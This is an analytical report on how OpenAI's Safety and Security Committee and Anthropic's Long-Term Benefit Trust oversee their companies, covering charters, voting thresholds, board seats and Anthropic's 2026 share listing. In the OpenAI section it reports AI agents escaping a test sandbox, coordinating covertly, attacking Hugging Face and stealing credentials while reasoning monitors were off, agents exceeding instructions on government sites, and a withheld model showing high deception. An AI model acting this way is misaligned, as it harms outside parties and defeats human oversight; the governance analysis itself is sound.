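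California could easily enforce this commitment if the company deleted the rule, but it would struggle to show that directors had broken it. Directors could argue in good faith that a quick release served the mission because it kept OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors. The Foundation could also sue as a large shareholder, but almost all the members of the board it would be suing are its own directors. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as decisions about safety and security.

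The Safety and Security Committee began as a much weaker body. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to advise the full board on "critical safety and security decisions", according to PBS's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training*. At first, its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports.

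The nonprofit's board defined the committee's current authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, which has not been published. Around that time, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model, and OpenAI promised in its *Update on safety and security practices* to give the committee regular reports on later models. By October 2025, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board.

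Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company, which the Foundation can enforce, gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California's attorney general receives a copy of the contract and of any important change to it, and must be told in advance if the Foundation plans a material change to the committee's authority.

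The committee's members have less protection. The memorandum names Kolter only as the first chair under the new structure. It does not require California to be notified if the board replaces him, although the chair may never sit on the company's board.

Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get that concerns safety or security. These rights do not entitle him to hear about problems that engineers or managers keep from the board. That was Toner's complaint about the old board, and the new agreements only partly deal with it.

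The Foundation may also demand staff, research access and other services from the company free of charge, where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, its board makes the final decision.

### What the attorneys general must hear about

The Foundation must give the attorney general of California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. An attorney general can use the notice period to ask questions, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but the right to notice does not include a veto.

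Between such events, the California office relies on meetings with senior people from the company, who must be available every quarter, and with members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, who must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to consult an attorney general before it trains or releases a particular model.

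### Two requests for delay

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for more information before its final review, and that waiting for it had delayed the model. He also said the company had not pushed back.

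Kolter gave this evidence under oath and is in the best position to know, and it shows that the committee does more than read reports. But the coalition's account of his examples gives no names or dates, so it is unclear how long the delays lasted, what they cost, and whether they came before or after the restructuring. Kolter also said the committee "requested" a delay, so his examples don't show how managers would respond to an order they disliked.

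### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that it had been testing the models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and that they had escaped. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

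Not For Private Gain compiles a chronology from OpenAI's technical report and other sources. From 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Some OpenAI staff noticed it that month but did not grasp its significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

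The agents then found another way out. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and only did so after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble had not been running on these evaluations.

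The important decisions were to continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July. The chronology attributes the first to OpenAI's incident responders and the second to the company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier failures or agreed to the restart. OpenAI has described only one role for the committee, saying afterwards that it would oversee the company's investigation.

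The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because nobody was releasing these models. Its wider remit covers model "development", and on any ordinary reading, better sandboxes or working monitors would count as mitigation measures. The committee could have demanded them, but only if somebody had told it about the problem.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI responded by slowing its own work. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. (Astra had played no part in the intrusion.)

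On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

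The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company judged its safeguards good enough for release and said it would make the model available soon.

All three posts describe these decisions as the company's own, and none mentions the Safety and Security Committee or an attorney general. That fits OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The framework also requires sufficient safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level, during development as well as before release, so managers had a written reason to pause even without pressure from the committee.

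The restart is a better test of the committee's power than the pause, because an approval right matters mainly when managers want to go ahead, as they did with the big training run on 28 August and with Astra's release. If "safety and security" covers the decision to resume training after a model has broken into another company, the committee should have had to approve that decision. OpenAI has not said whether the committee approved it.

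A second pause came in September. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it halted training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report carried by KQED. OpenAI said that it expected to pause again in future, and that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI itself to judge when it had met that condition.

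### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision earlier that day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

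OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 most resembles the power in the agreements of any decision in 2026, because it stopped a release. It was also a commercial sacrifice. But an employee explained it, and the public accounts describe it as the company's decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it "seemingly unilateral". He gives OpenAI credit for it but argues that a private company should not make that decision.

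The committee may still have been involved. Kolter described delays that nobody outside had known were the committee's work, and managers may have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because they expected him to object. But the public record contains no case in which OpenAI's managers wanted to train or release a model and the committee stopped them. It also does not show that an attorney general played a part in the summer's pauses or in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Bonta and Jennings may have raised the incidents with OpenAI privately, since the content of their offices' meetings with the company is not public.

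### The coalition's review

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a review of OpenAI's compliance, signed by lawyers and advocates from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The signatories had opposed the restructuring and still regarded it as "a major loss for the public", so they had no motive to favour the company.

They nonetheless found no definite breach. They rated five of the 20 commitments they checked as met, including the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. They "presumed" that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because they had seen no sign to the contrary. They called three potentially noncompliant: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the independence of the company's directors. The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.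 The large number of presumptions shows that even lawyers who follow OpenAI closely cannot check much of what it promised.

Their most practical complaint is about resources. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But if the committee does lack staff, the Foundation's board is partly to blame, because it has the right to demand staff and the final say on how many it needs.

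The reviewers also questioned the two directors who had joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The reviewers asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive a stock market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

The reviewers also criticized the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a model that passes the thresholds. It also left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI had not written when it declared Astra Critical. The reviewers thought the company was improvising. OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with Californian and European law. The reviewers called it a "watered-down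 version" of the first and suspected that OpenAI would take seriously only the commitments it could be fined for breaking.

OpenAI had already addressed that last point when it published the second document. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Both accounts can be true, because the older policy may still guide the company even though only the newer one exposes it to penalties. On the missing safeguards, OpenAI had conceded in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and had promised to revise the framework. The reviewers gave it some credit for this, but objected that the revision was coming after a serious incident when it should have come before.

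### Paul Christiano and the one-year deadline

The review noted that OpenAI had not yet named the second separate director, which it had to do by late October. By early September the OpenAI Foundation had announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he would recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

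He adds the kind of expertise that Rosie Campbell had found missing from the board after Altman's return. He is also the committee's second member with no vote or duties on the company's board, where he is only an observer.

Whether Christiano's appointment met the requirement depends slightly on which state's wording applies. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano make two, provided that both stay in their current roles, since an observer is not a director. The California Attorney General asked that, within a year, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board.

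That reading is possible but strained. The clause makes equal sense if "current" means a director in office when the deadline arrives, and a new director who never sat on the company's board serves its purpose at least as well as an old one who has left that board. Even Not For Private Gain did not press the stricter reading, and only urged OpenAI to "name a second nonprofit-only board director". In its announcement, the Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the two states but did not say it had met the requirement. On the more natural reading, it had met the requirement with more than a month to spare.

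## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its powers and its members

The Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and a competitor of OpenAI. The Trust holds a special share that gives it the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has next to no financial interest in Anthropic, while the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the business it oversees. Paul Christiano was one of the Trust's first trustees before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

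### The design of 2023

Anthropic first included a plan for the trust in its 2021 investment documents, under the name "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company spent the time until then reworking the plan with outside lawyers.

Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction to people outside it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what it does to them, but the general public can't. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, possibly including threats to humanity as a whole, before laws and social norms caught up. Because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, its directors could already lawfully weigh such effects. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue those directors, so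 the company created a stockholder whose interests differed from the others'.

Anthropic expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary business and intervene only in extreme situations, such as a choice between testing a new model thoroughly for catastrophic risks and getting it to market first.

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove directors. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees could fill one seat on a board of five at first, and would later fill two and then three. Investors from Series C onwards also got a board seat when the stock was created.

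Each step depended on the passage of time or on how much money Anthropic had raised. The last step gave the Trust the right to elect a majority of the board. According to the charter, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, this would happen on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the Trust gained the right in November 2024.

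Class T stock carries no economic rights and gives the trustees no vote on other stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The stock does entitle them to advance notice of certain actions. For example, the Trust must have five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock that carries half or more of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a more recent reading of the charter by the pseudonymous writer loops, adds that Anthropic must notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

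Notice is weaker than a veto. Trustees who dislike a deal have to persuade the directors they elected to stop it, or replace those directors, and five days is not long for either. On the public evidence, the Trust can block a decision only indirectly, when enough of those directors vote the way it hopes. Press accounts sometimes credit it with more power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions.

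The Trust has places for five voting trustees, who hold no equity in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust company, mainly to keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but need not follow them. The short terms are meant to make trustees re-examine one another often. As a result, a trustee who falls out with most of the others could also lose their seat within a year.

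### The unpublished trust agreement

Anyone can order Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware, but the charter covers only the share and its powers. The rules for the trustees are in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published when loops wrote in early October 2026. Until then, outsiders had to rely on descriptions by Anthropic and by Morley and colleagues, who had been Anthropic's outside counsel.

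According to the lawyers, a related agreement with the company lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broader than an ordinary stockholder's. But trustees, like the members of OpenAI's safety committee, can't ask about a problem that nobody has mentioned to them.

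The lawyers also wrote that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. AI Lab Watch's author at first suspected that this gave the company and its investors an easy way to subvert the Trust, but later reported in the LessWrong discussion that, according to an independent person, such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the Trust's rules. The author had not verified this explanation, but it fits Delaware's rules on enforcers for purpose trusts.

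The trustees are meant to see that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people it affects. Investors would have a clear route to court if they thought the trustees had neglected returns, but people who thought the trustees had neglected safety would have a much narrower one, if any.

A third document, the Voting Agreement, was also private. loops infers from the charter that the Trust is a party to it and notes that it might require the Trust to elect directors in certain ways, though no outsider had shown that it does.

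### Changing the Trust without its consent

Morley and colleagues describe several ways to amend the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also make a change alone, even if the trustees object.

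Anthropic calls this last option a "failsafe". The company regarded the Trust as an experiment and expected to get some of it wrong, so it wanted a way to correct mistakes, but one that would become harder to use as the Trust matured and the stakes rose.

AI Lab Watch found the percentages of stockholder votes needed to modify the Trust in the charter, after neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave them. The charter calls this requirement the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders can meet it either by a pooled vote of all the voting stock or by a class-by-class vote in which the founders, the Series A investors and the later investors must each approve. The percentages rose one year after the Trust gained its right to a majority of the board.

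| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| or class by class: founders' voting common stock | More than half | 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock | More than half | 50% |
| and other voting preferred stock | More than half | 75% |

The Trust's own shares don't count in the pooled vote, and neither does non-voting stock.

Suppose the voting stock carries 1,000 votes. Founders hold 300, employees and other owners of common stock hold 200, Series A investors hold 100, and later investors hold 400. In 2026 someone proposes removing the Trust's seats. A pooled vote needs 850 votes in favour, so 151 votes against would defeat the proposal. But it could still pass in a class-by-class vote with 225 votes from founders, 50 from Series A investors and 300 from later investors, or 575 in all. It could pass this way even if employees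 and the other owners of common stock all opposed it, because their 200 votes would not count.

To save the Trust, opponents must block both votes. Later investors with 151 votes could block both alone, because they would also hold more than a quarter of their own class. Founders with 76 votes could block the class-by-class vote, but they would need another 75 votes to block the pooled one. Under the older figures, the class-by-class vote needed only 403 votes in this example, fewer than the ordinary majority that Delaware already requires for an amendment. AI Lab Watch reasonably called the threshold "pretty low until November 2025".

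Under the charter that AI Lab Watch read, at least 75% of the directors, as well as the stockholders, had to approve such an amendment. On a board of five or seven, two directors could block it by voting against it. This protects the Trust well once it has elected several directors, provided that those directors want to keep the Trust.

The charter may protect the Trust even more than these figures suggest. AI Lab Watch noticed another clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while the Class T stock exists, which is until the Trust agrees to convert it. The author thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. But loops, reading the version of the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, similarly concluded that stockholders cannot override the Trust through the charter, so any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

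If so, the 85% figure could still matter. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all use the same amendment procedures. The charter's percentages were therefore the best available guess at those in the private agreement. But the lawyers were describing the documents as they stood in 2023, and outsiders could not check whether the charter and the agreement still matched.

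### Filling the seats, 2023 to 2026

The Trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. The table shows when it could fill each seat and when it did.

| Trust's seat | When the Trust could fill it | Director | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Planned for autumn 2023 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell | February 2026 |
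| Fourth | After the board grew to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 |

Kreps co-founded the data-software company Confluent, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and later worked in the first Trump White House. Longterm Wiki found that the February announcement of his appointment did not specify who had elected him, but loops concluded by elimination that it must have been the Trust.

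The appointment of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced the majority on 14 April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. That was well ahead of the deadline the company set in 2023, when it promised a majority within four years, but 17 months after the Trust first had the right to appoint one.

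Under the original plan, the Trust would have had a majority with three directors on a board of five. That left two seats for others, but three people already held seats: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors elected. So that none of them had to leave, Anthropic enlarged the board to seven and gave the Trust a fourth seat, which preserved its eventual majority. When Liddell joined as the Trust's third director, however, the board had six members including him, so the Trust's directors made up only half of it.

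The majority lasted little more than a month, until Kreps resigned in May 2026. He presumably left because of a conflict of interest, loops suggests. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October.

His empty seat mattered because the chief executive gets an extra vote in a tie, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. With six directors in office, the Trust's three could all have voted to delay a model and still lost to the Amodeis and Razavi. Dario Amodei would presumably have had no extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tie would have defeated the motion anyway.

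Even with all four seats filled, the Trust's directors may not have been able to decide every matter by themselves. Earlier versions of the charter required approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board for certain matters listed in a private agreement. The Trust's directors fell just short of 61% with either four of seven seats (57%) or three of five (60%). Anthropic dropped the clause from its charter in September 2026, though loops thinks the investors' director probably kept some powers under the private agreement.

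As far as the charter shows, neither the investors nor the managers had a vote on the empty seat. Unless the Voting Agreement restricted the Trust, it could have filled the seat and restored its majority whenever it found a suitable person.

### From AI safety and global health to national security

The Trust's membership changed almost completely in three years. The first five trustees came mostly from charities and research institutes. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, another health and development charity. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, an organisation in the effective altruism movement. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Paul Christiano was the only one whose career was in technical AI safety research.

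Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the Trust added no new member until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025. Fontaine was the head of the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank, and had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Anthropic linked his appointment to the growing importance of AI for national security, and Dario Amodei spoke of keeping democracies in the lead.

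On 21 January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust, and Bahl and Robinson left (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar was a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had also helped lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models. Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined on 9 July. Anthropic (2026) gave AI's likely effect on jobs and the economy as the reason for choosing him.

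In October the trustees chose Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees after his arrival: Stubbs, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, of whom only Shah remained from 2023.

Going by these dates, the Trust had not had all five trustees since Matheny left. From late January to early July 2026 it had only three (Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar), and Liddell and Narasimhan both joined the board in that period. So three people probably chose the directors who gave the Trust its majority on Anthropic's board.

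Cuéllar left the Trust in August, about seven months after becoming a trustee, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had planned to return to Stanford University after leaving Carnegie in July.

Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee, and his background suits the new job. But a rule against owning shares covers only one kind of financial interest. A trustee who might later want a senior post at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, who are among the people the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee. The speed of his move suggests that no long waiting period applied. A ban on working for the company for, say, two years after leaving the Trust would remove most of this temptation, though it might put off candidates with useful experience.

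### Whether the Trust was powerless

The main criticism dates from 2024, when AI Lab Watch suggested that the Trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently override or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. They might never have to use that power, since trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. The post also argued that Anthropic could easily publish the required percentage, so it was most likely withholding the figure because it would look bad.

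The charter only partly confirmed this. The thresholds were weak at first, but an 85% pooled vote is hard to reach, and the class-by-class vote at least requires most of the founders' stock. AI Lab Watch called the absence of anything bad in the charter "a small positive update", but still held that the crucial answers were in the trust agreement.

The post had also worried that Amazon and Google, two very large investors, might be able to put together a supermajority. That now looks unlikely. Each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, according to press reporting quoted in the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The same reporting cites Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, as saying that Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, carries no votes. The 2026 registration statement likewise describes a class of non-voting stock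 held mainly by "strategic business partners". But when so much stock has no vote, the founders and the remaining investors hold a larger share of the votes that count, and outsiders still didn't know how those votes were divided. (The planned stock market listing would give the founders 50.1% of the general vote.)

Anthropic and its lawyers never denied that stockholders could override the trustees. Morley and colleagues present the override as protection for investors against the trustees' mistakes. That is a fair reason to have one, since five people who choose their own successors could also go wrong, and in 2023 nobody had tried such an arrangement at an AI company. It is a weak reason to keep the terms private, though, and this secrecy was AI Lab Watch's main objection. Its author accepted that some other group might need power over the Trust, and suggested that if Anthropic would not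 release the agreement, an auditor could read it and publish an opinion.

A commenter on the same post suggested that Anthropic may have designed the Trust to free the company's leaders from investors who might object when they put something ahead of profit, rather than to restrain the leaders from chasing profit themselves. The two purposes overlap, but the arrangement frees the leaders more than it restrains them. An investor who wanted to replace Dario Amodei with someone more commercial would need the support of directors whom investors do not elect. Trustees who wanted to restrain him had to work through directors who had their own duties, and from May 2026 he also had a casting vote.

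In the discussion of AI Lab Watch's criticism, another reader distinguished between governance that is ineffective by design and in practice. By October 2026, ineffectiveness in practice was the more serious worry about the Trust. It had held the right to elect most of the board for almost two years, but its appointees had not held a majority for nearly all of that time.

In 2023, Anthropic argued that the Trust's power should grow slowly because young companies often work best with simple governance and because the company wanted room to correct an experiment. That explains why the Trust had to wait until November 2024 to gain the right to a majority, but not why it then took until April 2026 to use it. A better defence of the delay is that suitable directors are hard to find. They need experience running a large organisation, must be willing to take on the work, and must have no other business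 that competes with Anthropic or depends on it. Kreps's departure, if loops is right about the reason, shows how easily a good candidate can become unsuitable. But this difficulty hardly explains why the Trust also left some of its own trustee seats empty for more than a year.

The Trust was short of AI safety expertise. The registration statement of October 2026 still describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", but none of the four trustees then serving, and none of the directors the Trust had elected, had made a career of AI safety research. Christiano, the former trustee with the most expertise in AI safety, was by then overseeing OpenAI.

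Anthropic answers that AI will affect far more than technology, so the Trust needs people who understand security, economics and public institutions. Shah made a similar case for Narasimhan, who had spent his career bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. Broad judgement of this kind may well be more useful for choosing directors than knowing how to train a model. But the trustees also advise Anthropic's board and managers on how to reduce the risks of AI. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its own progress, starting with the technical problems of AI safety, and the trustees comment on that assessment at the end. To judge whether managers are right about a dangerous model, the trustees would need technical advice from someone other than those managers. The trustees could pay for it by using their right to request resources from the company.

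## Anthropic's trust during the disputes and the stock market listing of 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 each in an offering worth about $81 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. But Anthropic created a new share that gives seven of its founders, including its chief executive and its president, a majority in most other stockholder votes.

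The listing made some of the Trust's rules public. A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and a founders' agreement among them. The final prospectus followed on 19 November.

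### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to give their holders votes. In the table, a "general vote" is a vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
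| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them control the company's share of the vote, because they decide by majority how to cast it. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member. In *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Dina (2026) quotes Anthropic's comment that it is "still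 fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

The founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, and together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give away 98% and still cast 50.1% of the general vote, and Anthropic could issue any amount of new stock without reducing that percentage.

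*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Their Class N shares, however, carry no general vote. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip and computing companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into a new charitable fund, which is separate from the Trust.

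### Who prevails in five decisions

Suppose the general vote consists of 1,000 votes, of which the founders' share has 501 and all the Class A shares together have 499.

Neither group votes on the Trust's four directors, whom the trustees elect and can remove. Zinner reports that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval has to come from someone outside the Trust, the trustees can count on only three seats, the same number they had after Jay Kreps resigned in May. They do seem protected against the Airgas board's tactic of adding a seat and filling it, because Anthropic's registration statement describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's authorised members, however many there are, rather than as four out of seven.

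The founders choose the other three directors, because their 501 votes beat 499 for anyone else's candidates. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of these directors and the preferred investors elected the third, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. The founders have therefore gained control of the investors' seat, while the Trust has as many seats as before.

The founders could also defeat a shareholder proposal. For example, a pension fund might propose that Anthropic publish the results of every safety test that a model fails. If every Class A holder supported the proposal and the founders opposed it, it would fail by 501 votes to 499. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The trustees couldn't help the pension fund, because their share has no general vote.

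Public investors get a say if the founders can't agree. When no majority of the founders supports a position, their share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured the pension fund's proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and the proposal would pass. This should be rare with seven members, but it could happen if three were in favour, three were against and one abstained. Even then, the founders would vote their own Class A stock, and Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities.

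An ordinary charter change needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders. The founders have enough votes to give the stockholders' approval by themselves. If the Trust has filled its seats and its four directors vote together, they could block an amendment by refusing to propose it. They could also propose a new safety clause, but the founders could vote it down. The trustees also get a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the special rights of Class T. Employees have a separate vote on certain protections specified in the charter, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

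The listing may have changed the fifth decision, ending the Trust, more than any of the others. Before the listing, the main threat to the Trust was the stockholder supermajority that Morley and colleagues described. In June, Fortune (2026) called this a "kill switch" held by Anthropic's investors.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement, concludes that after the listing the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This fits the design of the Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on a short list of matters. How hard it would be to overrule the Trust depends on the share of employee votes that the charter and the trust agreement require. Outside investors can no longer form even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders.

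The employees are an uncertain safeguard for the Trust. The managers who might want to be free of it also hire, promote and dismiss them. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman within three days of his dismissal, when most of them had seen none of the evidence against him. An Anthropic employee who leaves for a competitor forfeits their Class E stock, so some of the people who had lost confidence in the founders would no longer have a vote. But many people may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, and the Class E votes at least give them a formal way to defend the Trust, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave.

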